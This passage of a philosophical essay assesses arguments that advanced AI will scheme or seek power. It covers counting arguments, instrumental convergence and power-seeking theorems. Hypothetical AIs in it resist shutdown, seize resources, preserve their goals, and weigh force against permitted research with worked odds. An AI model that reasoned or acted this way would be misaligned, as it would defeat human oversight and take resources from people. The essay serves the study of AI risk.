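Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody about a neural network learning to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems, and the network is trained on only 992 of them. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways are useless for addition. Networks trained like this do learn to solve problems that weren't in their training data, although the counting argument would predict that they memorize the 992 answers and fail on everything else.

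The bad networks do exist. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately produced networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Many were close neighbors of the network that ordinary training found. That network scored 98.5% on new data, and the neighbors scored below 53%.

Part of the explanation is that training has strong preferences. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) studies stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, the standard method of training a network by many small adjustments. How often SGD arrives at a particular function turns out to be close to how often a network with random weights would compute that function, among those that fit the training data. Random networks are exponentially more likely to compute simple functions than complicated ones. The possible functions are therefore nowhere near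 equally likely. (Whether simplicity would favor schemers is a separate dispute.)

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The rule gives different answers depending on how someone divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later essay, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord is then drawn at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. Picking the chord's two endpoints at random gives 1/3. Picking a random point along a random radius, and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, gives 1/2. Picking the chord's midpoint at random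 from inside the circle gives 1/4.

The hundred goals have the same problem. If someone divides each of the 10 benign goals into nine slightly different versions, there are 90 benign goals and 90 dangerous ones, and the chance of danger falls from 90% to 50% even though nothing about the AI or its training has changed.

Carlsmith doesn't put much weight on the strict counting argument. *Scheming AIs* compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner by counting restaurants. His area may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but that ratio is a poor guide if he might prefer Mexican food. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, which is that an AI seems to have lots of ways to become a schemer and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reply that people could once have made the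 same argument about networks memorizing their training data, and they would have been wrong.

I think the hazy argument survives this reply, but only as a reason not to dismiss scheming. A guess made in ignorance can be reasonable even if it turns out to be wrong. The success of networks at addition would count against scheming if whatever steers training toward correct addition also steered it away from schemers, but a schemer would have reason to add correctly too. Belrose and Pope make a stronger argument when they point to particular tendencies of SGD. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically when it notices subtle signs that it could get away with misbehaving.

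Evidence of this kind can quickly outweigh a count. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals, about a million trillion trillion, for every other goal. If each update during training ruled out half of the remaining unwanted goals, 100 updates would cancel that advantage, and training involves far more. In the example of the hundred goals, slightly more than three halvings would bring the odds from 9 to 1 down to even.

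A training update can only rule out a goal that leads to different behavior in training. Carlsmith describes an AI trained to find the exits of mazes, where a green arrow marks every exit. The AI might learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. More training on the same mazes can't rule out that goal, because looking for arrows leads to the same behavior as looking for exits.

In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one reader defended counting by arguing that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any way of dividing them up. The essay's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishingly small share would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. The author accepts that counting gives us some evidence, but thinks this evidence is weaker the further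 the count is from how people train AI systems.

The rule for updating the odds still works for any starting odds. But anyone who uses starting odds of 9 to 1 has to justify them by looking at training, because a list of goals can't justify them. The knowledge the goals require then raises or lowers those odds.

### Weakening the reason for a claim

A counterexample can also remove a reason to believe a claim without showing that the claim is false. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees and someone then discovers that its needle is stuck, the room may still be at 20 degrees, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so. Philosophers call a discovery like this an undercutting defeater.

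*Likely* may have the same problem as the claim about the room. Its defenders often argue that a good world model and a good planner serve any goal about equally well, so they will serve whatever goal training produces. The squid and the contented beings show that this general principle has exceptions. *Likely* could still be true, but its defenders now need a further reason to think that the goals training produces aren't among the exceptions.

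How much these exceptions matter depends on how likely an AI is to have goals like them. Learning that penguins can't fly shouldn't make anyone less confident that the next bird in the garden can. The zero hash is the same kind of exception, since nobody would train an AI to have a goal like it and an AI would be unlikely to pick one up by accident. The goal of maximizing contented beings is a bigger problem for the principle, because developers might well aim for something like it.

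Belrose and Pope describe another sort of exception, which is closer to how people build AI systems. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation. A second network, trained on past cases, scores each plan by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. Belrose and Pope expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would pick something silly, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to avoid lawsuits ruthlessly, for example by blackmailing the hospital into canceling all surgery. The second network learned what distinguished safe plans from risky ones in ordinary hospital records, so there is no reason for it to give blackmail an especially low score. Searching through more plans can find lower scores, but the scores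 are only a rough measure of lawsuit risk and become unreliable for strange plans.

This system falls outside Carlsmith's argument, which is about planners that understand what power would get them. But it shows that powerful search and an explicit score aren't enough for competent pursuit of the goal an observer would infer from the score. Carlsmith sees a similar risk in his own step from planning to power-seeking. He lists it among the places where his concepts are most likely to mislead, because someone could use "planning" in a weak sense when arguing that AI systems will plan and in a strong sense when predicting what they will do.

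There is also a reason to believe *Likely* that doesn't depend on the general principle. Developers keep the AI systems that perform well on many kinds of work, so any AI they deploy has already shown that it can plan, whatever its ultimate goals are. This is good evidence, but only about the work the AI has done. Years of success at the steel mill would show that an AI can negotiate with suppliers, get funding and anticipate what its managers will do, but not that it can raise squid.

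Carlsmith's definitions also don't require the AI to know how to achieve its final goal, though they do require it to have a fairly accurate picture of how to gain and keep power. So a defender of the catastrophe argument could give up *Likely* as a claim about achieving final goals and keep it as a claim about gaining power.

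## Why gathering resources and avoiding shutdown need little knowledge of the final goal

Someone who stops claiming that an AI would be good at achieving its final goal can still defend the catastrophe argument. The defense has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm comes from generic subgoals, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, rather than from the AI achieving its final goal.
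2. An AI can recognize and pursue these subgoals using only general knowledge of the world.
3. So an AI that doesn't know how to achieve its final goal could still do the harm.

The paperclip example makes the first premise hard to see, because the paperclip maximizer both takes people's resources and makes paperclips from them. People would lose just as much if it took the resources and never made a paperclip. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) mentions an AI whose task is to cure cancer. It might kidnap people to experiment on, or build so many robotic laboratories that they crowd out living things. The AI would do these things because it doesn't have a cure yet, and the victims would be no better off if it never found one.

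Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* gives an example that supports the second premise. A traveler lands on a distant planet and finds huge metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The traveler can't tell whether the builders wanted cars or computers, but can guess that they built the cables to carry energy, because carrying energy efficiently helps with many projects. If the traveler can see why the cables are useful without knowing what the builders wanted, an AI with only a vague idea of how to achieve its goal can see it too.

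The reply applies even to some goals that an AI will almost certainly never achieve. An AI that wants a file whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros will almost certainly never find one, but a billion times as many computers would give it a billion times the chance. If it cares about nothing else and loses nothing by taking the computers, it has a reason to take them. The reply fails for the AI that wants a number of apples that is both even and odd. Every plan, including taking over the world, has zero chance of achieving that goal, so the AI has no reason to prefer one plan to another.

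### What each subgoal requires

Bostrom discusses five generic subgoals. They differ in how much an AI would have to know about its final goal to pursue them.

| Subgoal | Knowledge of the world | Knowledge of the final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources | Where resources are and how to get them | That having more would help |
| Avoiding shutdown | That people can switch it off | That it would achieve more if it stayed on |
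| Better cognition | How its own mind works | Roughly which abilities it lacks |
| Better technology | Science and engineering | Roughly what it will need to build or do |
| Preserving the goal | How changes to an AI affect what it wants | For a redesigned successor, exactly what the goal is |

Money is especially useful to an ignorant AI because the AI can collect it first and find out later what to buy. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) describes a chess robot that has a reason to rob banks because it wants to buy chess books and hire chess tutors, which a robot that already played perfect chess wouldn't need.

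According to Arbital, an agent would have a use for all the energy it could get if, for every plan, there were a slightly better one that used one more joule. Even an AI that only wants to keep a button pressed could meet this condition. It could use the energy of another star to protect the button, raising the probability that the button stays pressed from 0.999 to 0.9999. The AI needs to know that more energy would help, but it doesn't need to know in advance how best to use it. An AI doesn't meet this condition if its task takes only limited effort and its goal penalizes large effects on the world.

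More specific subgoals require more knowledge. Almost any AI could conclude that it should get money, but only one that knew something about deep-sea squid could conclude that it should buy a pressurized tank.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the argument about resources. In their model, the universe is divided into separate regions, and an agent can use resources from one region to act in another. The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It is indifferent to a region if every possible state of that region gets the same score. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in a region that returns at least as many resources as it uses, such as building solar panels. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

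Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and taking resources from it would let the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ by only Δu in score, the agent still takes the resources whenever they raise its score elsewhere by more than Δu. An agent that cares slightly about people might therefore treat them no better than one that doesn't care at all.

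Whether a region contains a free lunch doesn't depend on the agent's goal. An agent could map all the free lunches before it had any idea how to achieve its goal, although it would need to know something about the goal to tell whether the resources would be useful. The theorem covers only agents that find the best possible plan, so it is weaker evidence about ignorant agents than it may seem. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model more or less assumes omniscience and can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start taking resources.

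Avoiding shutdown may require even less knowledge. In Scientific American in 2016, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same argument as Omohundro, using the example of a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. The robot has to know about its off switch to want to stay on, but it doesn't have to know where the coffee is.

An AI that knew it was bad at keeping squid might let people switch it off if a better squid keeper with the same goal would take over. But it would have to trust the replacement. Omohundro expects an agent to want to preserve itself even when it has copies, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of theirs.

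The usefulness of better cognition and technology depends more on the final goal, as Bostrom acknowledges. An agent that can get reliable advice from experts may not need to become an expert. He also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, an AI has no reason to develop a technology it doesn't expect to use. But faster computers and cheaper energy help with so many goals that an AI could start with those while still working out which special skills it needed.

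### Passing the goal on to a successor

Goal preservation is the exception on Bostrom's list, although part of it needs little knowledge of the final goal. Omohundro's chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. To resist, it has to notice that someone is about to change its goal, but it doesn't have to be able to describe the goal. Copying a goal exactly doesn't require describing it either, just as someone can photocopy a letter without being able to read it.

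Redesigning itself, or building a better AI to carry on its work, is harder for an AI than gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. Omohundro notes that an AI needs a precise model of its own utility function, the scoring rule U that ranks outcomes, to redesign itself completely. In *Successor alignment*, elifland and niplav use the title term for the problem an AI has to solve to build more capable successors that are aligned to itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this is about as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for people, and that many AIs would therefore choose not to improve themselves.

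In his example, an AI is rewarded for making paperclips during training, but it comes to value bending metal into the shape of a paperclip. It then trains a more capable successor using the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips than the first AI did, so it does better by the original reward. But the first AI valued bending, and it has created a powerful rival that will use the metal for casting instead.

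Salib describes an experiment in which something similar happened to an AI in a simulated world. Researchers rewarded it for opening chests, each of which required a key, and during training there were always more chests than keys. They then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half were useless. It seems to have learned to value keys at least as much as chests.

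An AI couldn't easily avoid this problem by writing its real goal into the successor. With current methods, what an AI has learned to want is spread across billions of numbers, and Salib argues that the AI would first have to interpret them. He also thinks the AI might not solve the problem by copying itself. If its goal were to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy would compete with it. He expects goals like this to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere. An AI that wanted living squid, no matter who kept them, wouldn't have to compete with its copies in this way.

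Running the same program on faster hardware is safer for the AI than training a new one. But the AI might have to build a semiconductor factory to get that hardware, which would give people more chance to notice. Salib adds that a large increase in speed alone could change what the AI cares about.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, understand the danger of doing so, and align a successor. If it can improve itself before it understands the danger, it will go ahead. If it has already learned how to align a successor, it can go ahead safely. Salib thinks that understanding the danger is the easiest of the three and aligning a successor the hardest, so an AI would usually know that it shouldn't improve itself by the time it could. This ordering is plausible, but it rests partly on the assumption that AI systems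 solve easier problems before harder ones, and he allows that they might not.

The squid AI could pass on its goal without knowing what squid eat, as long as it could make the successor care about squid. An AI that wanted as many contented beings as possible might have more trouble if it hadn't settled which beings have feelings. It would have to pass on that question too, and make sure the successor answered it in a way the original would accept.

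If Salib is right, an AI might lack the knowledge for a kind of self-improvement that many accounts of catastrophe rely on. That would make those accounts less likely, but an AI that can't build a trustworthy successor can still gather resources, for example by buying a second steel mill. It also has more reason to avoid shutdown, because there may be no other AI it trusts to pursue its goal.

### Agents that want resources for their own sake

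An AI that wants resources only as a means might be worse at getting them than a hoarder, an AI that wants them for their own sake. Yudkowsky discusses an objection of this kind on Arbital. If hoarders always did better, they would outcompete other agents in practice, and any agent capable enough to worry about would be a hoarder. An AI that wanted squid or paperclips would be much less of a threat because it would lose to the hoarders.

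Yudkowsky replies that pursuing one thing for the sake of another is so basic to competent action that any capable agent must do it constantly. His example plan for making paperclips has a long chain of subgoals, from exploring space to laying rails for a cart of titanium, and each must be pursued without ruining the subgoals above it. For example, "gather titanium" means "gather titanium in a way that still lets me build a probe."

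A hoarder would need almost the same chain of steps. It would also have to lay rails for the titanium without blocking the launch site, and build probes that bring back more resources than they use. The paperclip maximizer's chain has one more condition at the top, that the matter should end up as paperclips. Yudkowsky argues that this condition adds very little work, because both agents do most of their thinking about the steps below it.

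At the lower levels, an AI can mostly ignore what the titanium is for. It has to check the distant consequences only when it considers something drastic, such as building another superintelligence whose only goal is to lay rails. An AI that only wanted to hoard titanium would also have to make that check, because the other superintelligence might use up its hoard.

Yudkowsky compares this to chess. The best chess programs search for the move that gives the best chance of winning, and they protect the queen if that helps. They don't have separate parts that always favor protecting the queen or controlling the center.

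The chain argument supports the reply's second premise because it suggests that a final goal adds little to the difficulty of gathering resources. The argument works less well for goals like the one about squid, because an AI that doesn't know how squid live can't fully check the condition at the top of its chain. It might mine the sea floor for metal and discover too late that the squid bred there. Its ignorance therefore gives it a reason to be careful with anything that might matter to squid, including the deep sea, but not with cities, unless it thinks it needs the people in them.

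Christiano, in the comments on Arbital, suggests another way hoarders could have an advantage. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of which tend to spread themselves even when this works against the agent's goal. An agent that wants paperclips would have to keep suppressing these processes, while an agent that simply wanted to expand its influence could avoid that effort by letting them compete. Yudkowsky's chain is about plans for acting on the outside world, so it doesn't show how much effort the suppression would take.

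People would find little comfort in Christiano being right, because the most successful agents would want influence for its own sake and wouldn't need to know about anything like squid to get it.

### How ignorance can motivate preparation

An AI that doesn't know how to achieve its goal can gain a lot by finding out. Suppose the squid AI's only obstacle is choosing the right food. It can afford only one kind, and thinks shrimp and jellyfish are equally likely to be right. If it guesses, it has a 50% chance of success. If it finds out first, it is certain to succeed. In formal models, as Bostrom explains, the value of information is the difference between how well an agent can expect to do with it and without it, which here is 50 percentage points. The same fact is worth nothing to a paperclip maximizer, because it would never affect the maximizer's decisions.

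Learning costs something in practice, and some ways of learning are much more harmful than others. Suppose that the squid AI has three options, with these invented probabilities:

| Option | Chance that the preparation works | Chance of achieving the goal afterwards | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | None needed | 1% | 1% |
| Seize resources first | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Do permitted research first | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |

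The AI gets only one attempt, fails completely if its preparation fails, and cares only about its overall chance of success. Either kind of preparation makes it at least 20 times as likely to succeed as acting now would, so its ignorance gives it a strong reason to prepare. But it chooses the permitted research, which gives it a 22.5% chance of success, compared with 20% for the other kind of preparation.

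An AI that already knew how to succeed 60% of the time would act immediately, since neither kind of preparation offers anything close to that. Seizing resources would not be worthwhile even if the resources guaranteed success, because the attempt works only half the time. Successful research would have to raise the AI's chance of success from 60% to more than two-thirds to make up for the 10% risk that the research fails.

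In general, preparation is worthwhile if

*q × s > p*

where p is the chance of success if the AI acts now, q is the chance that the preparation works, and s is the chance of success afterwards. An ignorant AI has a low p, so it will prepare even if the preparation isn't very good. But p doesn't help it choose between force and research. For that, it compares the value of q × s for each.

Small changes could reverse that comparison. If the AI became slightly more capable and could seize the resources 60% of the time, force would give it a 24% chance of achieving its goal, and it would choose force. (The two options are equal when the chance of seizing the resources is 56.25%.) It would also choose force if people restricted its research so much that the 25% fell below about 22%. Similarly, the agents in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trade and cooperate as long as this brings them more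 than they could get by force or other means.

An AI that chose force in the original example would get the resources 50% of the time but achieve its goal only 20% of the time. In 30% of cases, it would take the resources and still fail. For the people who lost the resources, those cases could be just as bad as the ones where the AI succeeded.

So an AI might not seize resources even if doing so would help it, because another option might be better. Arbital gives the example of paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco, which would get someone there but is a bad plan if another seller charges $400. Carlsmith says that he left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now recommends comparing an AI's best option for seeking power with its best option that doesn't involve seeking power, taking into account how likely the attempt is to succeed and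 how bad failure would be for the AI. The example above treats every failure as equally bad, but an AI that wanted at least a few squid to survive might avoid force if failing would mean losing the squid it already had.

Time also matters, and people worry more about an AI that can wait. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into more computers, even if they would be useful. A squid AI with a similar deadline might have to act now and accept its 1% chance.

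An ignorant AI also has a reason to cooperate with people who know more than it does. The squid AI should want marine biologists to continue their work, at least until it has learned what they know. This protects biologists more than other people, and it might not last. After finishing the permitted research, the AI could compare its options again, and by then it might know exactly which ships and laboratories it needs.

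### A general world model is still necessary

The reply assumes that the AI knows a lot about the world in general. Arbital notes that an AI won't see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it tends to achieve more of its goals when it runs on more resources. It also can't want to prevent people from switching it off if nothing in its world model represents people or switches.

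*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, criticizes Omohundro's argument on the grounds that algorithms for particular optimization problems have no meaning outside the search space people define for them. An ordinary chess program, for example, searches through legal chess moves. A faster computer lets it search through more of them, but its search will never include disabling the off switch, because that is not a chess move.

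This is a good objection to the idea that any powerful optimizer will seek power. It is weaker against the reply, because the imaginary squid AI runs a steel mill and must already understand suppliers, managers and electricity. The narrowly trained agents that Millidge describes are closer to the chess program, since they learn only what affects their own reward. An AI like that could be both ignorant of squid and harmless because it knows little beyond what affects its reward.

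An AI might acquire generic subgoals without this understanding. Suppose developers often give a system more computing power and it then performs better. Training might reinforce whatever the system did just before it got the extra power, and it would come to seek computing power out of something more like habit than planning. The system would still need experience of getting computing power, so a program that has only ever seen a chessboard couldn't learn to seek it.

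An AI can also have the necessary knowledge and fail to use it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, compares this to a sociopath who feels no guilt but never thinks of robbing an elderly neighbor, even though it would be profitable. An AI might know about money and off switches but never consider a plan to take control of them. Developers might be able to filter out such plans before the AI considers them.

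But it would be hard to get the same safety by withholding knowledge. An AI can be useful at a steel mill without knowing anything about squid, but it needs to know how to get supplies, what its managers want and what happens when the power goes off.

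## When the value of power depends on the goal

An AI might not seek power because it knows too little about its goal to see that power would help, or because power would do little to advance the goal. The defense based on generic subgoals addresses only the first possibility. It shows that the squid AI can want ships and money before it knows what squid eat, but the defense assumes that a goal like this one gives the AI a use for more ships and money than it already has.

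Gaining more power first doesn't help with some goals. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If it first improved its own mind or developed new technology, the milk would arrive later.

The amount of special knowledge a goal requires is a poor guide to how much power would help achieve it. Power helps with maximizing the number of squid, just as it helps with maximizing paperclips. It doesn't help with working out by noon today what the squid eats, because there is no time to use extra resources such as a second steel mill. Several writers have tried to work out mathematically whether power would help with most goals.

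### Keeping options open

The best-known result comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which studies agents in a world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to a new state, and a reward function gives every state a number. The agent's goal is to maximize its total reward over time, with later rewards discounted by a rate γ between 0 and 1. At 0, only the next step's reward counts, and near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

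Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it like this:

*POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over reward functions R of [V(s) − R(s)]*

V(s) is the highest discounted total reward that an agent with reward function R could collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in, and the fraction at the front converts the total into an average reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state has more power, because the better of two random numbers averages 2/3.

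Suppose an agent can go left or right, and going right offers the same options as going left, except that the states have different names, plus some others. The theorem implies that, under some further conditions, going right is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if we take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, going right is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as going left is.

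For example, suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on can lead to any of three: many paperclips, many footbridges or many squid. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them, and the other 18, or three quarters, give the AI a reason to stay on. Each ranking with shutdown first can be turned into three of those 18 by swapping shutdown with paperclips, footbridges or squid.

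A related theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. Turner and colleagues conclude from it that such agents tend to avoid shutdown if there are at least two other states they could settle in forever. Whether an agent tends to keep its options open depends heavily on how patient it is. In their main example, if every state's reward comes from the same distribution, an agent with γ = 0 is equally likely to go left or right, because it looks only one step ahead and ignores how many options come later.

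These agents know exactly how their world works and always find the best policy. This is unrealistic, but it rules out ignorance as an explanation for what they do, so the theorems isolate the effect of what an agent values. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also describe a world in which moving to a more powerful state is suboptimal for most reward functions. Power is an average over reward functions, so a few that gain a lot from the move can raise the average even if most lose.

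In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption that agents find the best policy. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If each setting that leads to shutdown corresponds to n different settings that lead to staying on, then at least n times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown. The settings don't have to be goals. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6 and the agent dies only if the number is 1, so it "tends" to survive without planning anything.

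Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items such as keys and swords. An early deep Q-learning system never learns to leave the first room, so changing the items' rewards can't make it go elsewhere. An algorithm that explores further can learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword in another, and swapping their rewards changes which one it fetches. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and so to train agents that seek power under most reward functions.

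Retargetability is close to the goal-independent competence that the argument for AI catastrophe needs, and it has the same problem with goals that need special knowledge. If the mill's AI were rewarded for squid instead of steel, it might not produce any squid, though it might gather money to study them. But the theorem assumes that this kind of redirection happens, so someone would have to show separately that it does.

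### Counting outcomes in Dreamland

The result in the example with 24 rankings depends on counting shutdown as a single outcome. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move between any two states, and each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about keeping options open implies that most reward functions favor going there.

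To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the off switch stays and Dreamland is added as an option with 12 outcomes (an invented number). There are now 16 outcomes altogether, and three quarters of the rankings put a Dreamland outcome first. If Dreamland replaced the off switch, as in Thorstad's version, the share would be 12 out of 15, or four fifths. The same method that predicted an AI would resist shutdown now predicts that it will choose Dreamland, although nothing has changed about paperclips, footbridges or squid.

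Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive replies. They could accept the prediction, but then telling AI systems about Dreamland would be an easy way to remove the danger. Or they could reply that any sophisticated agent would regard 12 ways of counting sheep as much the same thing. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but it abandons the appeal to the number of states. If 12 states can matter no more than one, we can infer little about whether an agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

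A defender can make a stronger case by considering what the goals are about. An AI that wants paperclips, footbridges or squid gets none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. It would avoid both Dreamland and the off switch because its goal requires something to happen in the outside world. Developers have commercial reasons to train AI systems that get things done there, so we can reasonably expect many AIs to have goals of this type. But this is an assumption about which goals training produces, and it doesn't follow from a theorem that treats every shuffling of the rewards alike.

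### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow tests instrumental convergence differently. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, about whose desires we know nothing. The value she places on each way the world could turn out is random and independent of the others, with no outcome favored in advance. He then asks which choices she is likely to make if she is perfectly rational.

Given any two courses of action, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, some can be more likely than others to be Sia's first choice, and Gallow finds three biases of this kind. None of them is a general bias toward survival, resources, technology or a better mind.

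Sia is biased toward actions that leave less to chance. An action that is certain to produce one outcome is exactly as good as that outcome, which might be wonderful or terrible. A gamble over many outcomes is worth their average, and averages are rarely extreme, so a gamble rarely beats every alternative. If her desires follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's possible expected values is proportional to

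√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

where the p's are the probabilities of the outcomes. This is 1 for a sure thing and 0.5 for an even gamble over four outcomes. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He adds that new technology and a smarter mind would make her future harder to predict, so this bias may count against pursuing them.

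She is also biased toward keeping her desires. Suppose she can choose between two prizes if she keeps them, but her future self is certain to choose the second prize if she changes them. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes instead of leaving her with only one. If the values of the three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

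The remaining bias is toward choices that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for ten days and can take only one. Each day, she can take that day's prize or wait for the next. Nine of the ten possible plans involve waiting on the first day, so if she picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, there is a 90% chance that she waits.

This bias can work against staying alive. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans involve playing at least once, because taking the safe option first leaves her no further choices. So, other things equal, Sia will probably play if she sticks to her plans.

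A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that comparing whole plans is the wrong test. Suppose a world has a million time steps, and each action changes it slightly. An agent can also spend one step improving its technology, after which every change can be ten times as large. A particular plan that improves technology first is no more likely to be preferred than one that never does. But nearly all of the *best* plans might still begin by improving technology, because better technology lets the agent move the world much further toward almost anything it wants.

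In reply to an earlier version of the example, Gallow said that two of his biases had opposite effects, because there are more plans that involve gaining power but those plans leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then revised the example so that the number of actions never changes and nothing is left to chance, which removes both biases but keeps the advantage of better technology.

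The commenter is right that first moves matter more than whole plans for predicting whether an AI will gather resources. But in the example, getting the technology takes only one step in a million and makes all the others ten times as effective. For the AI delivering milk, any delay is a loss, and there is nothing to use the technology on afterwards. Whether a goal is more like the example or more like delivering milk depends on what the agent wants, how much time it has, and how many plans there are.

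### When options can't be ranked by power

Some choices clearly give an agent more power than others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more power in one position than in another if it could bring about every set of probabilities it could in the other, and some others too. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the extra power would let it do slightly better at *any* goal, the agent is almost certain to choose that position, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

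Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. Tarsney is more cautious about resources, because treating money or energy as useful for every goal requires a good deal of idealization.

In practice, most choices involve giving up one ability to get another, and then there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all options by power could correctly predict what agents with random goals are more likely to choose. The proof uses a choice between two abilities. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The agent can either rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one of them three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please likes every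 outcome except one, and an agent that is hard to please likes only one. Their chances of getting an outcome they like are:

| Agent | If it rules out one outcome | If it makes one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please | 11% | 25% |

The easy-to-please agent should rule out the outcome it dislikes, and the other agent should make its favorite outcome more likely. Without knowing what an agent wants, we can't tell which ability gives it more power. An AI that would be content with almost any future except its own destruction might want strong defenses and little else, while an AI that wants the oceans full of squid needs the ability to change the world.

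These differences matter less as power approaches its maximum. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so both agents in the table would always get what they want. Absolute power is probably impossible, but Tarsney shows that near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted to try unless it could expect to do very well without it or trying meant giving up a lot. The prediction that an agent will seek power is much weaker in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get close to absolute power and seeking it means giving up other things, such as a quiet life. So the more capable an AI is relative to everyone else, the less we need to know about its goal to predict that it will want power.

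### From useful to catastrophic

Being useful to an agent is not enough for something to be worth pursuing. Thorstad separates three claims that people often combine under the name of instrumental convergence:

1. *Goal Realization:* certain things, such as money or power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
2. *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
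3. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in a way that amounted to an existential catastrophe.

The catastrophe argument depends on the claim that the squid AI will try to get so much control over ships and everything else that people lose control of their future. This is a stronger claim than that more ships would help the AI, or that it will try to get more of them.

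Thorstad has many uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, becoming a billionaire would help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try because he would rather have the time it would take. Far fewer people want to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because they expect to fail and partly because most of them find the idea unappealing.

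The analogy with people helps only if an AI has something equivalent to these other values. An AI that wanted nothing except squid would have no scruples about robbing a bank. Thorstad accepts that AI systems may be somewhat misaligned, but points out that a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. To be dangerous, a system would have to give far too little weight to the loss of human control, or value something else so highly that the amount it could achieve would outweigh that loss.

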